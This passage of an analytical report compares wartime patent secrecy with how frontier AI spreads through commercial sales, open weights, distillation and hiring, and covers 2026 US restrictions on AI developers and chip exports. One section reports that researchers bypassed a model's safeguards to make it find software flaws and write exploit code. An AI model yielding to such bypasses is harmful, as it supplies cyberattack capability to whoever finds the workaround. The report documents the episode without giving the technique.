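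This suggests that secrecy delayed some products until after the war, but the evidence comes from a single company. The terms came from many firms' patents, so Du Pont may have been holding back its own inventions or unable to license other people's. Customers may also have found substitutes elsewhere.

### Did the inventions stay secret?

To find out whether the secrecy orders worked, Gross tracked 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles in the full text of other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents became no more common than words from other patents. Their use then jumped in both collections and stayed higher until at least 1955. In the books, words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump.

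The timing fits a policy that kept inventions out of print until the government lifted it. But the secrecy orders may not explain the whole pattern, because the government was also classifying its own research and the end of the war gave people new reasons to write about radar and other military inventions. The test also covers only printed material, so it would miss wartime espionage such as Fuchs's.

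### The peacetime law

Congress replaced the wartime powers with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, shortly before a peace treaty with Japan would have ended them and released the inventions that were still secret. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, a secrecy order lasts one year in peacetime, but the government can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can ask for an order's removal and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, although they may not know what prompted the order. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified. A version from 1971 included solar generators and inflatable boats.

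The patent office has little discretion over secrecy orders. The commissioner for patents must issue one once the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025).

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about patents, gives a later total of 6,543.

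New orders are still far less common than they were during the war. In testimony about the patent office, Squires (2026) reported about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than in 2024. That implies about 466,000 applications in 2024, when there was roughly one new order for every 1,300 applications, compared with one for every 25 during the war.

The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most secrecy orders now apply to government-sponsored inventions. Nestor calculates that private inventors, like the cryptographers who received orders in 1978, have recently received about 15 new orders a year. Because the government now usually funds the inventions it restricts, it would be harder to separate the effects of funding and restriction with modern orders than with those of the 1940s.

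Inventions rarely seem to benefit from a patent after their release from a secrecy order. When the Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked whether any of the inventions released that year had since been patented, the patent office had no record that any had. Nestor argues the law has also become less effective at keeping secrets. Since 2013, inventors have had more freedom to disclose an invention before applying for a patent, so a secrecy order may arrive after the information is public.

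In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on a proposal to also use secrecy orders to protect American companies' commercial advantage. Industry groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information, prevent some products from reaching the market and drive research away from the patent system. Gross found signs of similar effects in the wartime program.

### Why the two studies disagree

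Schmid could count citations only for published patents, so the most restricted inventions are missing from the study. The number of secrecy orders gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Gross reports 1,171 new orders between 2005 and 2015, or about 530 over a five-year period like the one that Schmid studied. Suppose that all 530 inventions had belonged to the 35 organizations and had received no citations. The average for military inventions would then have been lower by

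530 ÷ (2,112 + 530) ≈ 20 percent

which would have turned a negligible gap into a clear one. The true figure for secrecy orders is probably smaller, because many went to other organizations and much of the sample was not American. But classified work that nobody tried to patent could widen the gap again.

Average citations per patent also don't measure how many inventions there are to cite. A closed defense system could produce fewer useful inventions even if later patents cited each published one as often as a civilian invention.

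The wartime orders are better evidence about restriction, because the government imposed them on firms whether or not it was their customer. Follow-on invention suffered where the owner had no government research contract, so restriction can slow the spread of knowledge without a monopsony. This evidence cannot rule out a separate effect of having a single buyer, because the contractors differed from other firms in size and in their permission to share secrets, and some firms without research contracts may still have sold goods to the military.

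Gross counted citations in American patents, while Schmid counted citations in patents from the American, German, Japanese and British offices and two international systems. Neither study measures how quickly foreign armies acquire weapons, since a military that copies a foreign missile has little reason to file a patent in any of these systems.

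## Commercial AI: how many customers push capabilities outward

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from companies that sell to almost anyone. Anthropic, a leading developer along with OpenAI and Google, sold shares to the public in November 2026. It first had to publish a prospectus describing its finances and risks, so readers can compare its customers with a weapons contractor's.

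### Who pays for frontier AI

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). That figure may leave out agencies that buy its models through a cloud company or a defense contractor, but the government is still clearly a minor customer. By contrast, the large aircraft makers of the early 1960s sold almost everything to the government and its prime contractors.

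*Anthropic*, a company profile by the technology research firm Sacra, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74 percent of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. No single customer accounted for more than 10 percent, so angering one would put at most a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at risk, whereas a weapons contractor that angers its government may lose all of its home business.

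Anthropic does depend on a few large companies. Its five biggest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. It also owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and all three resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

OpenAI is still private and publishes less. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. Annualized revenue extends revenue from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI's best-known Pentagon contract, from June 2025, is worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon spent all of that in a single year, it would equal 0.4 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

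Investors cover the costs that revenue from customers does not. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its public offering brought in another $81 billion. OpenAI needs investors more, because it lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Some governments also invest in frontier AI. State-backed funds from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar hold shares in Anthropic but do not specify its products.

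The Pentagon's budget requests are also large, but most of the money is for things other than AI computing. For fiscal 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, up from $225.9 million a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That office develops drones and the software that lets them work together. The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for the military's own AI computing under a new program, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Anthropic spent more than twice as much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

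Much of the Pentagon's request was also uncertain. Breaking Defense (2026) found only $1 billion of the drone group's money in the base budget. The Pentagon put most of the rest, and all of the $4.2 billion, into a request for mandatory funding, which needs a separate act of Congress. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion in mandatory funding for new technology and autonomy. According to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the total mandatory request into regular funding. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, the Pentagon's technology chief told Freedberg (2026) that if the separate act failed, the department would have to decide how many traditional weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones.

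Unlike a contractor whose government pays for development, Anthropic has promised to spend money it has yet to earn. Sacra puts its commitments for computing and leases at $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Roughly a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the prospectus. If that share still holds, American customers supply about

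$80 billion × 2/3 ≈ $53 billion

of the annualized revenue that Sacra estimates for October. This is less than the coming year's commitments, before salaries or anything else. Anthropic has about $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so losing its foreign customers would not ruin it at once. But it could hardly have made promises on this scale if it had expected to sell only at home.

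Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The company's debts still give it a strong reason to find customers.

### Access and prices

A foreign customer who pays for a frontier model sends requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls and gets back answers, but never receives the model itself. This lets a developer serve a new country without building a factory or delivering equipment. Amazon, Google and other partners, which already have business customers around the world, handled about 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026.

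Access to hosted models spreads quickly, but the seller can also end it quickly. An air force can keep flying a fighter for some time after a quarrel with the supplier, while a user loses a hosted model as soon as the developer closes the account. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers because of American export restrictions (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to serve customers in China or Russia, which limits how far the search for revenue spreads their products.

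Competition weakens any one seller's control. Many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new versions appear. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the two months before December, partly because its latest model disappointed customers. A developer that holds back its best product for long can therefore expect to lose business, and a buyer refused by one seller may find another. Gheorghe described the same weakening of control in the nuclear market when suppliers competed.

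Competition also lowers prices. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents, or 1/750 as much, less than 18 months later. This test is an extreme example, since the average rate would have cut the cost only about 47-fold in 18 months.

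Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still rose 47 percent, because customers used the models much more. A weapons contractor that cuts its price rarely increases its revenue this way, because its one customer will not buy enough extra weapons to make up for the lower price.

Falling prices matter most to poorer buyers. A capability that only a rich organization could afford to use widely in early 2025 now costs almost nothing. A small country's intelligence service can process a million documents for a sum that would barely buy a vehicle. The newest models still cost more. Anthropic, for example, charges five times as much for Fable 5.1 as for its smaller Sonnet 5.5.

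### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download and run. Giving away such an expensive product suits companies that are behind. A developer with a second-best model cannot charge much for access, so it may gain more by winning over programmers who will later pay for hosting or support. Amazon, which rents out computers, earns money when customers run a free model on them.

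Open weights also help Chinese developers reach foreign customers who do not want to send their data to China. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American hosting firms could run it on computers in the United States. Such releases also spread Chinese technology to American developers. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on an earlier Moonshot release.

Western companies have followed. In late October the French developer Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on December 1 as an American alternative to the Chinese models. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026), Ergo completed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared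 with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much to run. The same article reports that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, they are still some months behind. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because a model can do well on a familiar test but poorly on long, unfamiliar work. Even a one-year delay would be much shorter than Russia's delay of more than two decades with stealth fighters.

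A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Running a large model does take serious equipment, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if each takes up half a byte, they fill 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, holds 141 gigabytes, so

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 10 chips

is the minimum, and serving many users takes far more. A hobbyist would find that expensive, but a defense ministry would not, provided that export rules let it buy the chips.

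### Copied outputs, hired staff and published papers

A company can learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In a process called distillation, it asks the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples cost them less than $500. Distillation appeals to companies because it saves them much of the cost of working out what good answers look like.

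Developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but the rule is hard to enforce against customers who use false names. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in presenting their progress as copied. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models, and the developers' own research also contributed a good deal.

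The seller earns money from such customers until it removes them. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers every kind of violation, and distillation may be a small part of it, but it shows that a seller loses revenue by enforcing its rules.

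Employees who change companies bring knowledge that a competitor could not get by querying a model, such as which training methods failed. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, and former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. California, where many AI developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees may not take documents or disclose trade secrets, but they inevitably bring their experience to the new job.

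Rivals pay a great deal for that experience. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That year, the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. An engineer on the B-2 could also change jobs, but for many years only one other company did similar work, and secrecy rules covered both.

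Most of this movement of researchers is between American companies, so it explains less about how AI spreads abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. So DeepSeek's researchers must have learned much of what they needed in China, with the help of published research.

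Published AI methods can spread as easily as RSA encryption did, and newcomers have gained a great deal from them. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The paper brought Google recruits and prestige, but it also gave competitors the foundation of their products. DeepSeek benefited from this openness and contributed to it in January 2025 by explaining how it had trained its R1 model to work through problems step by step. Academic groups reproduced parts of the method within weeks.

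### What developers keep to themselves

The same need for revenue gives leading developers a reason to publish less. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and the sources of its training data in 2020. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed some of their questions.

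OpenAI also hides its models' full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason when it began doing so in 2024. A rival that could read each step would have better material for distillation.

Selling access to a model therefore resembles Urenco's practice of selling enriched uranium but keeping its centrifuge technology secret. A company that buys access to Anthropic's models can use them for years to write software or analyze documents without learning how to train one. People can learn more from open-weight models, since anyone can examine their structure and train them further for a new purpose. But most developers that release weights withhold the training data and many details of the method, so the recipient would still struggle to produce the next version.

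Developers may even have a reason to limit the sale of a capability. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's central business plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A model that speeds up a developer's own research might be worth more in the laboratory than on the market, at least temporarily. The leading developers already have stronger models than the ones they sell, partly because safety testing delays release, but competition has so far pushed them to release new models every few months. If AI takes over much more of the research, a company with millions of customers could decide to keep its best models private for purely commercial reasons, which would slow the spread of its most valuable technology.

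### Horowitz's two futures

Horowitz describes two ways AI might affect the military balance. In the first, the algorithms that armies want closely resemble those that companies build for civilians, so AI spreads quickly to armies around the world and the leading country cannot stay ahead for long. Horowitz compares this future to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. In the second, countries such as the United States and China gain a lasting advantage. This could happen if armies cannot easily adapt civilian AI and need technology from military research, which is harder to copy. It could also happen if computing becomes so expensive that only the richest companies and countries can afford the best systems.

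Horowitz was writing in 2018 about narrow AI, systems built for a single task such as recognizing objects in pictures. Project Maven, an early American military program, used such systems to analyze drone video, which Horowitz noted is much the same problem as tagging holiday photographs. Today's models are far more general, which strengthens the case for the first future. One model can summarize a legal contract or an intelligence report, and can find weaknesses in software whether the user wants to repair it or attack it. Anthropic sells one underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1 and, with different safeguards, to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences as Mythos 5.1. It can withhold the more sensitive capabilities from ordinary customers, but it did not need a separate military research program to develop them.

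Armies have adopted commercial AI models quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that gave about three million military and civilian staff access to Google's Gemini. In October 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military purchasing notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a support vehicle that used a DeepSeek model. The notices and the vehicle show that China's army looked to a civilian company, though not that the systems work in the field. Most other armies could also use DeepSeek's models, since anyone can download them.

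There is less evidence for a military-only branch of AI, but funding the drone group's budget request could create one. Breaking Defense reports that companies are already working with the group to test software that coordinates many drones at once. Civilian customers have little need for aircraft that search for targets together while an enemy jams their radios. If Congress provides tens of billions of dollars for such work, the market may look much more like the one for stealth aircraft, with one domestic buyer and a product designed for it. It is too early to judge how hard the software would be to copy.

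Computing costs support the second future more strongly, at least for training. The $69.8 billion Anthropic must spend in a single year is more than France's military budget in 2024. Few governments could pay for a frontier developer of their own, and China's large companies have much less computing power than American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that one of the largest Chinese AI data centers has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

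The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although Chinese developers have much less computing power. More efficient methods, published research and distillation have evidently made up for much of the difference. American developers' extra capacity may matter more for running models than for training them, because a country with more chips can run more AI agents at once. It would keep that advantage even if both sides had equally capable models.

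So far, AI fits Horowitz's first future for countries that want to use a capable model and his second for countries that want to build the best one. The two futures overlap because falling prices and open weights let countries cheaply obtain models that were at the expensive frontier a year earlier. The leader stays ahead by only months, which is less time than an army needs to introduce almost anything new.

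### What an army can do with a bought model

Armies have trouble using commercial AI partly because much of their data is secret. Developers train their models mostly on public and licensed material, which includes few submarine sonar recordings or classified satellite images. An army that wants a model to handle such material must supply examples, and Horowitz stressed that artificial data could not yet replace real experience. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese military researchers had adapted one of Meta's open-weight models for intelligence work using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. That is a tiny amount compared with the model's original training data.

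Classified work must also run on isolated networks, where the developer cannot update the model as easily as it does for other customers and its engineers need clearances to diagnose problems. A new version may be several months old before officials approve it. Because models now improve so quickly, an army that pays for the best one can still end up using a model no better than what its adversary could download for free. The Pentagon's request for its own AI infrastructure may be an attempt to shorten this delay.

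A model is also of little use in a war until someone connects it to radar, maps, intelligence files and the systems that send orders, many of which are old and do not work together. Palantir does much of this work for the American military in the current version of Maven, a system for finding and choosing targets that reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude. A foreign army can buy access to a similar model far more easily than it can obtain a system built around its own weapons. The knowledge needed to build such a system develops inside armies and their contractors, where secrecy rules still apply.

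Commercial sellers can also refuse an army's terms, which a contractor that earns nine-tenths of its income from the Pentagon could hardly do. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

After acquiring a technology, people still have to learn to use it well. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of scouts for its battleships. Horowitz recalls that the Japanese and American navies turned it into a mobile airfield. An early adopter of AI could similarly misjudge how best to use it, or rely on it too much.

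The American war with Iran in 2026 was a warning of the second danger. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) says that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the one at Minab.

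## Government restrictions on AI in 2026

The US government is a minor customer of Anthropic and does not own its models, so its main power over the company is to restrict it. In February 2026 the Pentagon, as a customer, demanded new terms of use, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department, as a regulator, ordered the company to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline within hours.

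### The Pentagon as a customer

Anthropic was at first a willing supplier to the Pentagon. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, and through Palantir it became the first frontier developer with models on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He later gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

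President Donald Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work about a day later, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

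The Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws in early March, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could still use Anthropic's models.

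The Pentagon and Anthropic have not reconciled. In June Hegseth wrote that the department had expelled Anthropic "forever," and the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Fortune, 2026). The lawsuits were ongoing in August. In October Anthropic's prospectus listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

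Anthropic could easily absorb the loss of the contract because it had other customers. Its annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February, so the contract would have supplied at most about 1.4 percent of it, even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year. The designation was more dangerous, because a government that buys little from a company can still hurt it through customers that sell a lot to the government. Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell its models. The formal version covered only the use of Anthropic's models in Pentagon contracts, but the company's finance chief still told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

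Anthropic's revenue grew severalfold during the year despite those losses, so in hindsight it could afford to refuse. But OpenAI also has a huge civilian business, and it signed. Having many customers gave Anthropic the option to refuse, and it probably did so because of its managers' views about surveillance and weapons.

The government has since tried to depend less on suppliers' consent. In June Trump signed a memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. It bars commercial vendors from disabling systems those agencies rely on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. This can bind companies that want military contracts, but a company that doesn't need them can turn them down.

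### The order of June 2 and the letter of June 12

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, other parts of the government spent the spring working with the company on a policy for such models. Trump signed the resulting policy, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

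The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models.

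On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, was open to anyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted organizations. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Restrictions on foreigners' access to encryption had similarly limited what Americans could buy in the 1990s.

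The government acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In an interview reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

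Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that a rule strict enough to recall Fable would halt new releases across the industry. It later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could write the same exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the letter cut off a capability that Fable's users could still get from Moonshot, a Chinese competitor beyond the department's reach.

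### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it needs a license for a particular export and takes effect at once, without public comment. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

The legal basis was uncertain. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security.

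A harder problem is that Fable's users never receive the model. The rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States apply only when that technology is "released". An Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights clearly has access to it, but a customer sees only its answers. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. It had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

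The government's best reply is that answers alone are enough for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the running version, but the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States still exclude that version. Rozenshtein offers the government another argument, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. That would support a ban on certain answers more easily than a ban on the whole model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

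The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the episode did not settle how far the power extends.

### What ended the withdrawal, and what it cost

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

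Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter for the model, developed with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, quick notice of new bypasses and a share of its computing power for research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. The government gained some of the influence that a weapons buyer has when it pays to inspect and adjust a design before delivery, but it did not pay for the model.

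The direct cost was bearable. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45 percent higher than in the second quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures, so Anthropic earned roughly

16.8 ÷ 1.45 ≈ $11.6 billion

from April to June. If it had earned nothing at all for the 18 full days that Fable was offline, it would have lost about $2.3 billion (11.6 × 18 ÷ 91). The real loss must have been much smaller, because all its older models stayed available.

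That same month, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) warned that the order might put buyers off. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, lowered its estimate of the chance of an offering before May 21, 2027, from about 88 percent to 78 percent. The offering went ahead in November 2026 and was the largest on record.

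The damage to American exports in general may last longer. Brookings argued that the order badly damaged the administration's program to promote American AI abroad by strengthening foreign calls for "AI sovereignty," meaning national systems that Washington cannot turn off. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, thought such restrictions could hand business to Chinese competitors. American restraint in exporting drones similarly sent buyers to China and Turkey. A government considering a hosted American model now has to plan for losing it suddenly, but Fable came back so quickly that many customers may have accepted the risk.

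### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. It did so on June 26 and told the government who the partners were. The company said this should not become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. No law had required the delay, which lasted less than two weeks.

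Critics from across the political spectrum called the arrangement licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the June order had really set up involuntary preapproval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than open licensing because companies have almost no way to dispute decisions. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained to Politico of an "almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reported.

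In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the order had called for and decided not to publish it. Semafor reported that companies that were not at the briefings might stay out because they didn't know what it involved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that during the 30-day review developers would keep models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log everyone who did. These are milder versions of the rules for stealth aircraft, and they last a month instead of decades.

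Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, followed it with *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Conner (2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

"Licensing" is accurate for June 12, when the letter imposed a license requirement on two named models. It fits GPT-5.6 less well, since OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A two-week delay does a developer little harm compared with even a modest chance of a worldwide shutdown, so volunteering can be rational. An earlier analysis in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a law behind it, but courts can do little when companies agree to a request.

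The dispute is mainly about who should decide on AI restrictions and by what rules, since few people involved think the government should have no power to restrict AI. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that a different administration might also have restricted Mythos, and it wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure and court review.

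So far the system has delayed the release of American models but not prevented it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released several stronger models since July. The system also has little influence over developers in other countries. The framework says that nothing in it restricts open-weight models after release, and a source told Axios that Chinese companies have no reason to seek Washington's favor (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The best-known chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips.

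### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and the United States has restricted its sales to China since 2022. Each time the rules tightened, the company designed a weaker chip to comply. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that even the latest of these chips, the H20, needed a license. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

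The next changes mostly favored Nvidia. In May 2025 the department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan that would have capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the control list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in public and to Trump in person that the controls were giving the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market. In July the government said it would license the H20 after all, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia also opposed a proposal to make chip companies serve American customers first, and Congress left it out of its annual defense act.

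New rules in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for H200 exports to China with case-by-case review. They capped shipments at half the volume sold to American customers and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. Within nine months of blocking a weaker chip, Washington was taking a share of the income from a more powerful one. This gave it a financial interest in exports, though a smaller one than France and Israel have in their arms sales.

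Nvidia's lobbying was probably not the only cause. Trump was also negotiating with China over trade and rare minerals, and some of his advisers believed that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But few weapons makers could have lobbied as Nvidia did, because it already earned most of its income from commercial customers and could present China as a large market that the United States was giving away.

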